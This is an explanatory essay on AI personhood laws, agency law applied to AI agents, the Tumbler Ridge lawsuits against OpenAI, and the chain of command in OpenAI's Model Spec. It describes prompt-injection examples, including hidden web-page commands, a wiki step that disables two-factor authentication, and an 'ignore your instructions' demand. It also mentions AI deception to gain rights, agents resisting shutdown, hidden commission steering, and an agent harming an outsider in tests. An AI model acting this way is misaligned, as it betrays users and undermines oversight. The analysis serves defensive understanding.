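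Rost overstates the problem when he says the laws close the question "permanently", because a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote. But a legislator would have to introduce the repeal, and Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told HPPR (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026) that he can introduce only eight bills a year. Few legislators with that limit would use one of their bills to repeal an old law on AI personhood.

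### Rights and an off-switch

Several prominent figures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have worried that AI rights would make it unlawful to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law would still permit a shutdown. States can already dissolve companies, so shutting down an AI with only a company's status would pose little legal difficulty. The case is harder for a future AI with rights like a human's, which Alexander and Simon assume would include a right to continue existing.

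They distinguish a kill-switch, which deletes the AI, from an off-switch, which suspends it while storing its weights (the numbers that training produces) and current state. Deletion would destroy such an AI and be hard to justify, while suspension would only restrict its liberty. The law already restricts people's liberty for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment, subject to fair procedures. Suspension may even be milder than detention, since a suspended program, unlike a prisoner, does not live through the lost years.

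This answers the claim that rights and an off-switch are legally incompatible. But a hearing takes time, and a dangerous system might act within minutes. A suspension that nobody ever lifts would also be hard to tell from deletion.

Alexander and Simon try to limit the danger by proposing that an AI person would need, beyond intelligence or consciousness, a robust tendency to act morally and the ability to keep promises. A system that nobody could align would therefore probably not qualify. But human beings don't lose their personhood by behaving badly. If an AI's rights depended on good character, whoever judged its character could remove those rights by finding it untrustworthy, and a deceptive system could gain them by behaving well until it was granted them.

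### The comparison with slavery

In *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people will probably build machines whose moral status nobody can determine. If people mistakenly give such machines full rights, they will sometimes sacrifice human lives for "empty shells", but if they wrongly withhold rights, they will commit "the moral equivalent of slavery and murder". Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Full Rights Dilemma*, calls these machines debatable persons. He also thinks corporate status would barely help them, because a state can dissolve a corporation.

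Others reject the comparison. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, and that corporate rights are a better analogy than human rights. *Tool or Colleague?* objects to treating AI as the next group in a long expansion of rights, as advocates have done for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees.

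History supports the critics in one respect, because Judge Ruffin did not doubt that Lydia could suffer when he denied her the law's protection, whereas people dispute whether AI systems can suffer at all. Schwitzgebel's argument allows for this dispute because it is about acting under uncertainty, but anyone who just calls current AI systems slaves assumes that they can suffer.

The comparison with slavery is more useful as a warning about who decides legal status. Slaveholders profited from how the law classified the people they held, and AI companies have money at stake in the status of their products. A company might deny that its AI has interests in order to sell its labour, or assert them in order to resist regulation. An enslaved woman could contradict her owner, but a company can train its AI to claim or deny having feelings, so the AI's testimony is weak evidence. If copies of an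 AI could vote, their owner might gain power from them much as slaveholders did from the three-fifths clause.

### What the statutes leave open

The statutes deal mainly with whether an AI can hold rights, and less with whether it can receive protection or give orders. In Idaho and Utah, an AI cannot hold rights unless the legislature changes the law. In Tennessee, it cannot claim what the state code gives to a "person".

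Whether an AI could be a protected party is less settled. Alexander and Simon note that many states protect animals by law without making them persons, and a legislature could forbid cruelty to an AI in the same way. Utah's ban covers animals as well as AI, and legislators are unlikely to have meant it to repeal the state's cruelty laws. The Ohio and Missouri bills would make protection harder to defend because they declare that AI systems have no feelings. Neither bill would stop a developer from treating its own models with more caution. Anthropic, for example, calls the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain".

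None of the enacted laws addresses whether an AI can be a principal. A firm can set up one AI agent to assign work to ten others, and the ten will follow its instructions whether or not Idaho law treats it as a person. The Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills would bar an AI from holding corporate office, but they would not settle what the ten agents should do when the first one exceeds the firm's instructions.

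## Whose instructions bind an agent, and whom the agent must protect

An AI agent that exceeds a firm's instructions raises an old legal problem. Merchants have long sent other people to buy and sell for them, and judges had to decide when the resulting bargains were binding. The rules they developed, called agency law, involve a principal, an agent, and the third party the agent deals with. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which is not law but which courts often follow. An agency relationship begins when the principal asks the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees.

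### A buyer who overspends

Suppose a bakery makes Maya its purchasing manager, prints business cards with that title, and tells her never to spend more than $10,000 on one order. She then orders a $15,000 oven from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit.

Actual authority is the authority an agent reasonably believes she has, based on what the principal has said and done. It includes implied authority to fill gaps in the instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. Nobody has mentioned cost, so she may reasonably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one. Maya has broken a clear limit, so she has no actual authority to buy the oven.

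The bakery must pay for it anyway, because Maya had apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. The bakery gave Maya her title, and suppliers expect a purchasing manager to buy ovens. Once it has paid, the bakery can claim its loss from Maya. For a similar overspend, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) would make the agent pay the excess, which here is $5,000.

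This puts the risk on the bakery, which chose Maya and could have told its suppliers about the limit. If it had told this supplier, the supplier could not reasonably have believed she had authority, and the bakery could refuse the oven. A person also can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. If a temporary worker phones the supplier, calls himself the purchasing manager and orders an oven, the bakery owes nothing, and the supplier can sue him for claiming authority he lacked. An AI agent ignores this rule if it obeys anyone who claims by email to be its principal.

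Maya also owes the bakery a duty of loyalty, which means acting for its benefit in everything connected with her job. If the supplier sells her an oven for $9,000, she may not bill the bakery $10,000 and keep the difference, even though she has respected the limit. She also may not take a secret commission, even if the price is fair. The bakery therefore doesn't have to anticipate and forbid every way she might cheat.

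### When the client is a company

A company can give instructions only through people, and those people may disagree with each other or act against the company. Its lawyers need to know which of them to obey.

In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the American drug company Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed employees, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. An appeals court limited attorney–client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, to the senior people who would act on the legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that junior employees can get a company into legal trouble and often have the facts its lawyer needs.

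The privilege belongs to the company, though, not to the manager who answered the questions. The company can give it up and hand his answers to prosecutors. Lawyers therefore begin such interviews with an "Upjohn warning" that they represent only the company.

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, which most states have adopted in some form, an organisation's lawyer represents the organisation itself, acting through its authorised officers and directors. Suppose the bakery's finance director tells its lawyer to draft false invoices that hide bribes to a health inspector. The lawyer may not help with the fraud. If the scheme is likely to do the bakery substantial harm, she must normally report it to someone more senior, and if necessary to the board. If the board insists on a clear violation of the law, or fails to deal with it, she may tell outsiders, but only as much as is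 needed to prevent substantial harm to the bakery. California does not allow this disclosure to outsiders. If the director has her dismissed for reporting him, she must make sure the board knows.

These rules work well against a rogue officer because the lawyer knows whom to approach next. They are weaker against a rogue board because the board has the final say on what the client wants. They also protect the company rather than its customers, although a separate rule lets lawyers reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A developer that tells an AI agent to serve "the firm" faces the same difficulty, and needs to specify whom the agent should turn to when a manager gives an order against the firm's interests.

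### Minors and adults under guardianship

Some principals can give instructions, but not fully binding ones. In most American states, a 16-year-old who buys a car can cancel the contract, though she must pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food. She can still cancel if she sends an adult agent to buy the car, because using an agent doesn't give her a legal capacity she lacks herself. The seller can't cancel, which gives adults a reason to be careful about selling to children.

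An adult can lose legal capacity if a court finds that she can't manage her own affairs, for example because of dementia, and appoints a guardian. A guardian with full powers may decide where she lives, what medical treatment she receives and how to spend her money. If she had already chosen an agent, the agent's authority traditionally ended when she lost capacity. American states now recognise durable powers of attorney, which let a person choose an agent whose authority continues after she loses capacity.

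Guardianship can also outlast any obvious need for it. In 2008 a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, the state's term for guardianship of an adult. She kept releasing albums and performing in Las Vegas while her father and others controlled her money and much of her private life. Her father drew a salary from her estate. The court ended the arrangement in November 2021, a few months after she told the judge that she wanted her life back.

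Article 12 of the UN disability convention challenges this whole system by recognising that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The UN committee's 2014 general comment requires states to offer supported decision-making and to abolish substituted decisions, such as those a guardian makes. States may not remove a person's legal capacity because she makes decisions poorly. If significant efforts fail to establish what she wants, others must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences.

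The committee has a good argument about fairness. Everyone takes advice on difficult decisions, and people without disabilities are allowed to make foolish ones without a court testing their mental capacity. Such a test is also easy to abuse, because a doctor or relative can treat the person's disagreement as a symptom.

Several governments reject the committee's reading. Australia ratified the convention on the understanding that it allows substituted decisions as a last resort, and Canada reserved the right to keep using them. The text gives these governments some support. Article 12 requires measures to be proportionate and to last for the shortest possible time, and those limits would be odd if they applied only to help that a person is free to refuse.

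There are practical objections too. Someone must decide for a woman in a coma, whatever the law calls the decision. A man in a manic episode may insist on giving away savings he wanted to keep a month earlier, and the general comment doesn't make clear whether to follow his present preference or his settled will. Supporters can also manipulate the people they help. A nephew who "supports" his aunt in signing over her house may be harder to catch than a guardian who has to file accounts with a court. Peru compromised in 2018 by abolishing guardianship for most disabled adults while letting judges appoint supporters for people who cannot express their wishes at all.

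Most people under guardianship, unlike a river or an idol, can contradict the person who speaks for them. Even a state that keeps guardianship could therefore require guardians to record what the person said she wanted and to justify any departure from it.

### The warning that Tatiana Tarasoff never received

An agent may also owe something to people who give it no instructions. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was spending the summer in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents,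 and Poddar killed her that October.

The common law normally imposes no duty to control other people or to warn of the danger they pose. A stranger who overhears a threat in a bar, for instance, has no duty to warn anyone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient creates an exception. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning her or calling the police. Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote that patient confidentiality must yield when disclosure is essential to prevent danger to others.

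Justice William Clark, dissenting, thought the duty would cause more violence than it prevented, because dangerous people who need treatment would avoid it or hide their thoughts if a therapist might report them. Justice Stanley Mosk doubted that therapists can reliably predict violence. He would have let the family sue only because these therapists had in fact predicted it, and would not have extended the duty to violence a therapist merely should have predicted. Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing states that adopted such laws at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This somewhat supports Clark, but the effect seems large given how few killers are in therapy, and homicide rates change for many other reasons.

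Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not identified a victim. Since 1985, a California statute has made therapists liable only when a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Texas rejected the duty altogether in 1999.

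### Chatbot companies and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, injured dozens more and then killed herself. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its staff had discussed calling the police, but the company did not call them.

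Teachers, students and a principal who survived the Tumbler Ridge school shooting sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

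In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss these suits (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)). In a filing that became public on 7 December, it denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which arises when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). It has made a similar argument in Florida about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

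OpenAI can reasonably argue that a chatbot company differs from a therapist because it has to search the conversations of a vast number of strangers, while a therapist knows a few dozen patients. Suppose ten of 100 million users are planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the rest would produce about 10,000 false reports to the police. Many would expose people who were writing fiction or asking for help. The therapist's rule might not help the Tumbler Ridge families anyway, unless the shooter's messages identified her targets.

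Mosk's narrower rule fits the families' claim better because, if the province is right, OpenAI's own staff noticed the danger and recommended a call. A duty limited to such cases would produce few false reports. But a company could avoid the duty by not reviewing conversations, so lawmakers might have to require some review. The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooter, a claim that depends on what ChatGPT told her and doesn't require a duty to warn.

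### Loyalty and hidden instructions

Several legal scholars have used agency law to work out what AI agents owe the people who use them. Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a law professor, imagine a user who asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user has paid less than her limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer. AI developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and this agent could seem to be all three, but a human buying on her behalf would have broken the duty of loyalty by doing the same.

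A company can arrange this through the system prompt, which gives the model instructions that users usually don't see. Under OpenAI's published rules, these instructions rank above the user's own. Commissions may also give the company a strong motive. Desai and Riedl note that one AI shopping service, Daydream, earns a 20% commission.

Whether such an instruction is disloyal depends on whom the agent represents. A shop's assistant may decline to recommend a competitor, as any salesperson would, but an agent a customer has chosen to shop for her may not steer her this way. The danger arises when a shop's assistant presents itself as working for the customer.

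Riedl and Desai would train agents to be loyal to the user except where loyalty means breaking the law. This would limit an agent's freedom to act on its own values as well as on the company's deals. In another of their examples, an agent pays extra for a record player because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, so a user who never asked for this misses the best price. They would also have agents disclose whom they act for. Bots already book restaurant tables to resell them, and a restaurant that can't tell a reseller's bot from a customer's assistant may lose money on an empty table.

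Letting users override every instruction would go too far, because hidden instructions also stop people from using a model to defame others. Agency law has a more precise rule, which lets a human agent take a commission if the principal knows about it and agrees. Applied to AI, that rule would forbid secret conflicts of interest without affecting safety restrictions, though a line in terms of service that nobody reads would be poor evidence of agreement.

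In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers loyalty to a single user too narrow a goal. An agent that runs an online shop could please its owner by charging some customers unfair prices or buying from polluters, so Kolt wants agents to promote a wider range of interests. Desai and Riedl reply that weighing many stakeholders' interests can prevent a decision unless someone ranks the stakeholders. They are right if everyone affected becomes a principal, but other people can be protected parties instead. Maya doesn't need to weigh the supplier's wishes against the bakery's to know that she may not defraud the supplier.

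Kolt also examines vague orders, such as telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The order doesn't specify which goods the agent may sell or how it may advertise them. A human agent must infer what the principal reasonably wants and sometimes ask, and Kolt suggests designing AI agents to be unsure of their principals' goals so that they ask too. Knowing when to ask is difficult. OpenAI's Operator agent bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees, without checking first, but an agent that checks every purchase saves its user little work.

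Agency law also covers delegation, such as when a firm's AI agent assigns work to ten others. An agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint subagents, except in an emergency, and subagents must follow the principal's instructions over those of the agent who appointed them. If the first AI exceeds the firm's instructions, the other ten should therefore follow the firm, which they can do only if someone has told them what the firm's instructions are.

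### Refusing illegal orders

If the bakery tells Maya to buy stolen ovens, its order is no defence, and the risk of prison gives her a reason to refuse. An AI agent faces no such risk, so a principal who can't find a human accomplice might use one instead. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the agents' principals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts their argument that agency law always assumed that agents had their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, principals could profit from harm to other people.

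The proposal depends on the quality of the law. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 commanded American citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. A designer could reduce this problem by forbidding an agent to break the law but not requiring it to help enforce the law. But the 1850 Act made it a crime to hide a fugitive, so even the weaker rule would have stopped an agent from sheltering one. Supporters can answer that it would also be dangerous for AI agents to choose which laws to obey, and that most illegal orders are for ordinary crimes such as fraud.

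Existing law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. One person may ask a public office for its records, for example, but a million agents asking on the same morning could overwhelm it. The paper considers training AI systems in accepted methods of legal reasoning, so that they follow the spirit of a law as well as its letter, and says legislators may need to change some laws.

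### An agent that nobody can sue

Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent. It is an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it, although the drafters added the words "at present". Air Canada argued the opposite after its chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare, claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline liable.

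If the bakery replaced Maya with an AI agent, and the agent ordered the same $15,000 oven from the bakery's usual account, the bakery would probably still have to pay, because the supplier would have good reason to trust the order. But the bakery would have no employee to recover the $5,000 from, and Desai and Riedl expect AI companies' terms of service to disclaim responsibility for such errors.

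The threat of a lawsuit or dismissal also gives Maya a reason to stay within her limit. The bakery can switch off its AI agent, which prevents further orders but does not deter the software beforehand. Kolt adds that switching an agent off may be expensive if a business depends on it, or difficult if the agent resists. Alexander and Caviola suggest giving an AI money that a court could take, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a reason to put it ahead of its principal's. The duty of loyalty exists to prevent that conflict. Penalties also would not prevent the many mistakes that come from incompetence.

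Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law to identify harms and rely mainly on technical controls to prevent them. The bakery could give its agent a payment card that declines anything above $10,000, and its bank could reverse some mistaken purchases. These controls suit a spending limit, which a bank can check, but they can't detect that the agent passed over a cheaper oven to earn its developer a commission. To find that out, the bakery would need a record of every offer the agent saw and someone independent of the developer to check it.

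## How OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the people an AI deals with

Whose orders the bakery's AI agent follows depends largely on the company that trained the underlying model, though a payment card can limit what the agent spends. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The first version came out in 2024 and the newest on 29 October 2026. That day, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that five values now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

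The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 therefore still shows how the ranking of people works.

### Six levels of authority

Every instruction that reaches the model has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI calls this the chain of command.

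| Level | Source of the instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | A ban on sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a message it adds to the conversation | Different rules for users of different ages |
| Developer | A business or programmer building a product on the model | A shop's order to steer customers towards its own goods |
| User | Whoever uses the product | A request for a recipe |
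| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Web pages, quoted text, the output of other programs, and the model's own earlier messages | A command hidden in a web page |

OpenAI's Model Spec treats OpenAI, the developer and the user as principals, ranked in that order. Its root rules are mostly prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The Spec also sets user-level defaults, such as telling the truth, which a user or developer can override only by asking explicitly.

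The model first collects every instruction that might apply, from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction has the same level of authority as the message or section that contains it. The model then follows all of these instructions except those that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, those that a later message at the same level replaces, and those that look like mistakes.

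### One booking and three instructions

Suppose the firm has built its travel agent on an OpenAI model and put its limit of $200 a night in the developer message. The employee again asks for a room near the station, where rooms cost at least $260. While searching, the agent opens a hotel's web page with a hidden instruction for AI agents to cancel the guest's other reservations.

The firm's limit has developer authority and the employee's request has user authority. The hidden command arrives as the output of a browsing tool, so it has no authority and the agent doesn't treat it as an instruction. The agent can't book a $260 room because that would break the limit, but it should still respect the employee's dates and could offer her the nearest room under $200. It may still use the prices and addresses on the hotel's page.

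The employee might reply that her manager has approved the $260. Her message has only user authority, so it can't lift the firm's limit even if she is telling the truth. Unless the firm has allowed for exceptions, someone would have to change the developer message, whereas a human travel clerk could phone the manager.

The case is harder if she tells the agent to follow the hotel page's instructions for completing a booking. A user can delegate authority to a web page this way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), since October 2025 models may also treat some tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An agent needs a rule like this, because it can't book a room without following the page's instruction to enter a guest's name. But it must then judge which of the page's instructions the employee meant it to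 follow. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security steps on a company wiki, and an attacker has added a step that disables two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm.

### Authority follows the channel

The application that runs the conversation labels each message as coming from the system, a developer, a user or a tool. The model doesn't choose these labels and can't check who wrote a message. Developers may send it any sequence of messages, including replies attributed to the model that it never produced. OpenAI writes that when a business connects its own software to the model, the assistant has "no way of knowing" whether there is a user distinct from the developer. A message labeled "user" may come from a customer, the developer, or a program feeding in data.

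Authority therefore depends on the channel a message comes through, not on who sends it. One advantage is that nobody can gain a higher rank just by claiming it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a customer orders a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for $1, and the chatbot refuses. Similarly, under agency law, people don't gain authority just by claiming to be agents.

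But anyone who gets into a channel gains its authority. A thief with the employee's unlocked laptop can give the travel agent the same commands she can, and someone who steals the firm's login can raise the price limit for everyone. Texas Democrats exploited a similar weakness by giving a different body the power to exclude Black voters. An attacker can move a command from a web page, where it has no authority, into a message that has some.

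OpenAI relies on the model's judgement to catch some of these attacks. In one example, a user pastes in an article whose last line asks the assistant to search her email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. She didn't put the article in quotation marks, so if only the channel mattered, the line would count as her own instruction. The assistant should summarise the article and ask whether she meant the last line. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a similar example from the newest version, in which an agent that pays bills automatically must ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. Both checks depend on the request looking odd, so a thief who used the employee's laptop to book an ordinary hotel room would probably pass.

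The higher levels limit the damage a thief can do. A thief using the employee's account can't exceed the firm's limit, and one using the firm's account can't override the root rules. Those rules still apply even if a system message says the model is in a "safety testing mode".

The Spec also covers an agent that assigns work to ten others. The first agent must keep the ten within the limits its user agreed to and make sure they obey any order to stop. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version bars a model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. Whether the ten treat the first agent's messages as orders depends on which channel the firm's software puts those messages in.

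### People outside the chain

OpenAI says it aims to prevent serious harm "to users or others", and it calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission. Its red-line principles, which did not change in 2026, rule out using its models for terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, among other harms. They also rule out "targeted or scaled exclusion", manipulation, and eroding people's participation in civic life. When an instruction is unclear, the model should consider what third parties would plausibly want.

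The hotel clerk is one of these "others". OpenAI defines "developer", "user" and "token" (a unit of text that a model processes), but not "others", "third parties" or "humanity". An open word like "others" makes it harder to exclude people unnoticed, because a drafter who wanted to leave out hotel clerks would have to say so. The firm that defined protected parties as its "employees and customers" could exclude them without mentioning them. But an open word also leaves doubtful cases to whoever applies it. "Others" could include an elephant or a frozen embryo, though "humanity" and "human rights" suggest that OpenAI was thinking of people. The red-line principles don't list the human rights they refer to or name a treaty that does.

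"Exclusion" is even vaguer, because the principle doesn't specify what people may not be excluded from. A landlord with one flat and forty applicants has to turn away thirty-nine. If he tells the model to reject everyone with a foreign-sounding name, that is presumably targeted exclusion. But he could instead use a proxy rule, such as rejecting everyone from three postcodes where most residents are immigrants, and the model would have to guess his purpose from the list of postcodes.

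The red lines are also promises by OpenAI, not direct instructions to the model. OpenAI carries them out through root rules, usage policies and monitoring. An outsider can't invoke them in a conversation, because her words reach the model only as text without authority.

The model also may not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by reporting a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to detect violations of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer a case to the police if someone faces an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A potential victim therefore depends on the company's decision to call the police, which it did not do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

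Outsiders may have lost some protection in October 2026. The 2025 version had a root-level section on side effects, with an instruction to prefer methods that cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users". Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved the section to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override a rule that partly protects other people. The change may matter little in practice, since users could already authorise many side effects and the root rules against serious harm remain. Outsiders also gained something, because the new version's value of care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

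OpenAI promises less to people who use its models through other companies' products than to users of ChatGPT. It commits to giving ChatGPT's users reliable safety information and telling them about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require it.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained its models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. It prefers models that follow the chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result.

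OpenAI also doubts that smarter models will make the rules unnecessary, because people disagree about what "helpful and safe" means and intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and the public would have nothing specific to dispute. With written rules, someone who gets a bad answer can find out whether the model malfunctioned or did what OpenAI intended.

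OpenAI's reason for giving developers so much freedom is less convincing. OpenAI trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive. Competition may protect a shopper, who can try another shop's assistant, but it doesn't protect the employee, whose firm chose the travel agent for her, or the hotel clerk, who isn't the agent's customer.

The goals in the 2025 Model Spec include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. But the model is not allowed to pursue revenue for OpenAI, so it should tell a user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough. A developer's assistant may still promote the developer's products, which raises the problem of hidden instructions and divided loyalty.

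### Whoever holds the top level

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec called the top level of authority "Platform" and gave OpenAI's own system messages the same authority (OpenAI, 2025). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz called platform-level instructions "essentially a full backdoor", because whoever could write them could make the model do anything within its abilities. The spec also said that the model must not let moral or logical arguments from a lower level change how it reads a higher rule. OpenAI wanted to stop users from talking the model out of its safety rules, but this would also stop them from talking it out of rules that someone had corrupted.

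OpenAI partly met the objection in September 2025, when it renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above system messages. An employee who can write only system messages can no longer override the root rules. Someone who can both rewrite the Spec and train a model on the new version still has nobody above them. Rewriting it is not enough, because a model is supposed to follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones. The 2026 version adds a section on human oversight, which says the model should report signs that someone has compromised that oversight. A report helps only if it reaches someone willing and able to act on it.

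Mowshowitz would prefer a model with some ability to sense for itself when something is morally wrong. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, comes closer to this. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles, which he describes as rules of action. The contrast may have grown in 2026, when OpenAI cut back its principles on loving humanity and being curious as part of removing "style guidance".

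A model with good character might protect someone whom no rule mentions, or refuse a corrupt order from the people in charge. But its developer trains that character, so whoever controls the training could corrupt it, and outsiders would find this harder to spot than a changed rule. OpenAI's own argument also applies, since a model that acts on its conscience acts on values its developer chose. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore a problem for both companies. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgment if the people in charge act badly, while OpenAI's makes it easier for outsiders to see what those people have ordered.

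### Who can amend the Spec

OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution that needs something like case law to settle unforeseen cases. The comparison is weakest on amendment. Amending the US Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and among the states. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Under the process OpenAI describes, nobody outside the company has a vote, and the number of group members who must agree isn't specified.

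Between September 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI published at least five updates to the Model Spec. Some flexibility is reasonable because models keep gaining abilities that earlier drafters had no reason to consider. For example, the rules on how far an agent may act without asking date only from September 2025. But OpenAI can use the same process to remove a protection as quickly as it can add one, which may be within a month.

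This process also fits poorly with the red-line principle that "humanity" should control how people shape AI behaviour. OpenAI itself has written that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made some changes where they did not. The company ran the survey and decided which changes to make, so the respondents had only an advisory role. In October 2026, OpenAI again invited the public to point out disagreements, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

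The main safeguard is that OpenAI publishes its rules, which it argues constrains change because any change has to be explicit. This worked when OpenAI moved the section on side effects, because Mowshowitz could find the move in the public changelog and complain. But developers and users may not know that OpenAI has added a system message to a conversation, let alone what is in it. A reader who commented on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* wanted OpenAI to promise that it would keep publishing the full Spec, and also to disclose the rules for models it uses only internally. The reader wrote that a public Spec full of good principles would be "cold comfort" if OpenAI used an internal one to tell a more powerful model to serve its interests.

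OpenAI also checks its own compliance. On its alignment blog, it describes giving a model test prompts and having another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the answers against the Spec. Staff compare the grading criteria with human judgements, which should catch some errors, but OpenAI owns both the grading model and the model being tested.

Outsiders can at least test whether the Model Spec is clear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave several companies' models 300,000 scenarios and scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed particular values. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, but the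 researchers also linked the scenarios with the most disagreement to problems in the wording of OpenAI's Spec, then the only detailed one available to the public. They could publish those problems, but only OpenAI could decide whether to correct them.

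## Tests of whom AI systems obey and whom they protect

A developer can publish a clear ranking of the people an AI deals with and still train a model that doesn't follow it. Independent researchers have tested this, mostly by staging a conflict and recording whose side the model takes. The best models handle short conflicts between two instructions well but do much worse when instructions have many ranks. Some have also attacked an outsider who was an obstacle to finishing a long task.

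### Two instructions in conflict

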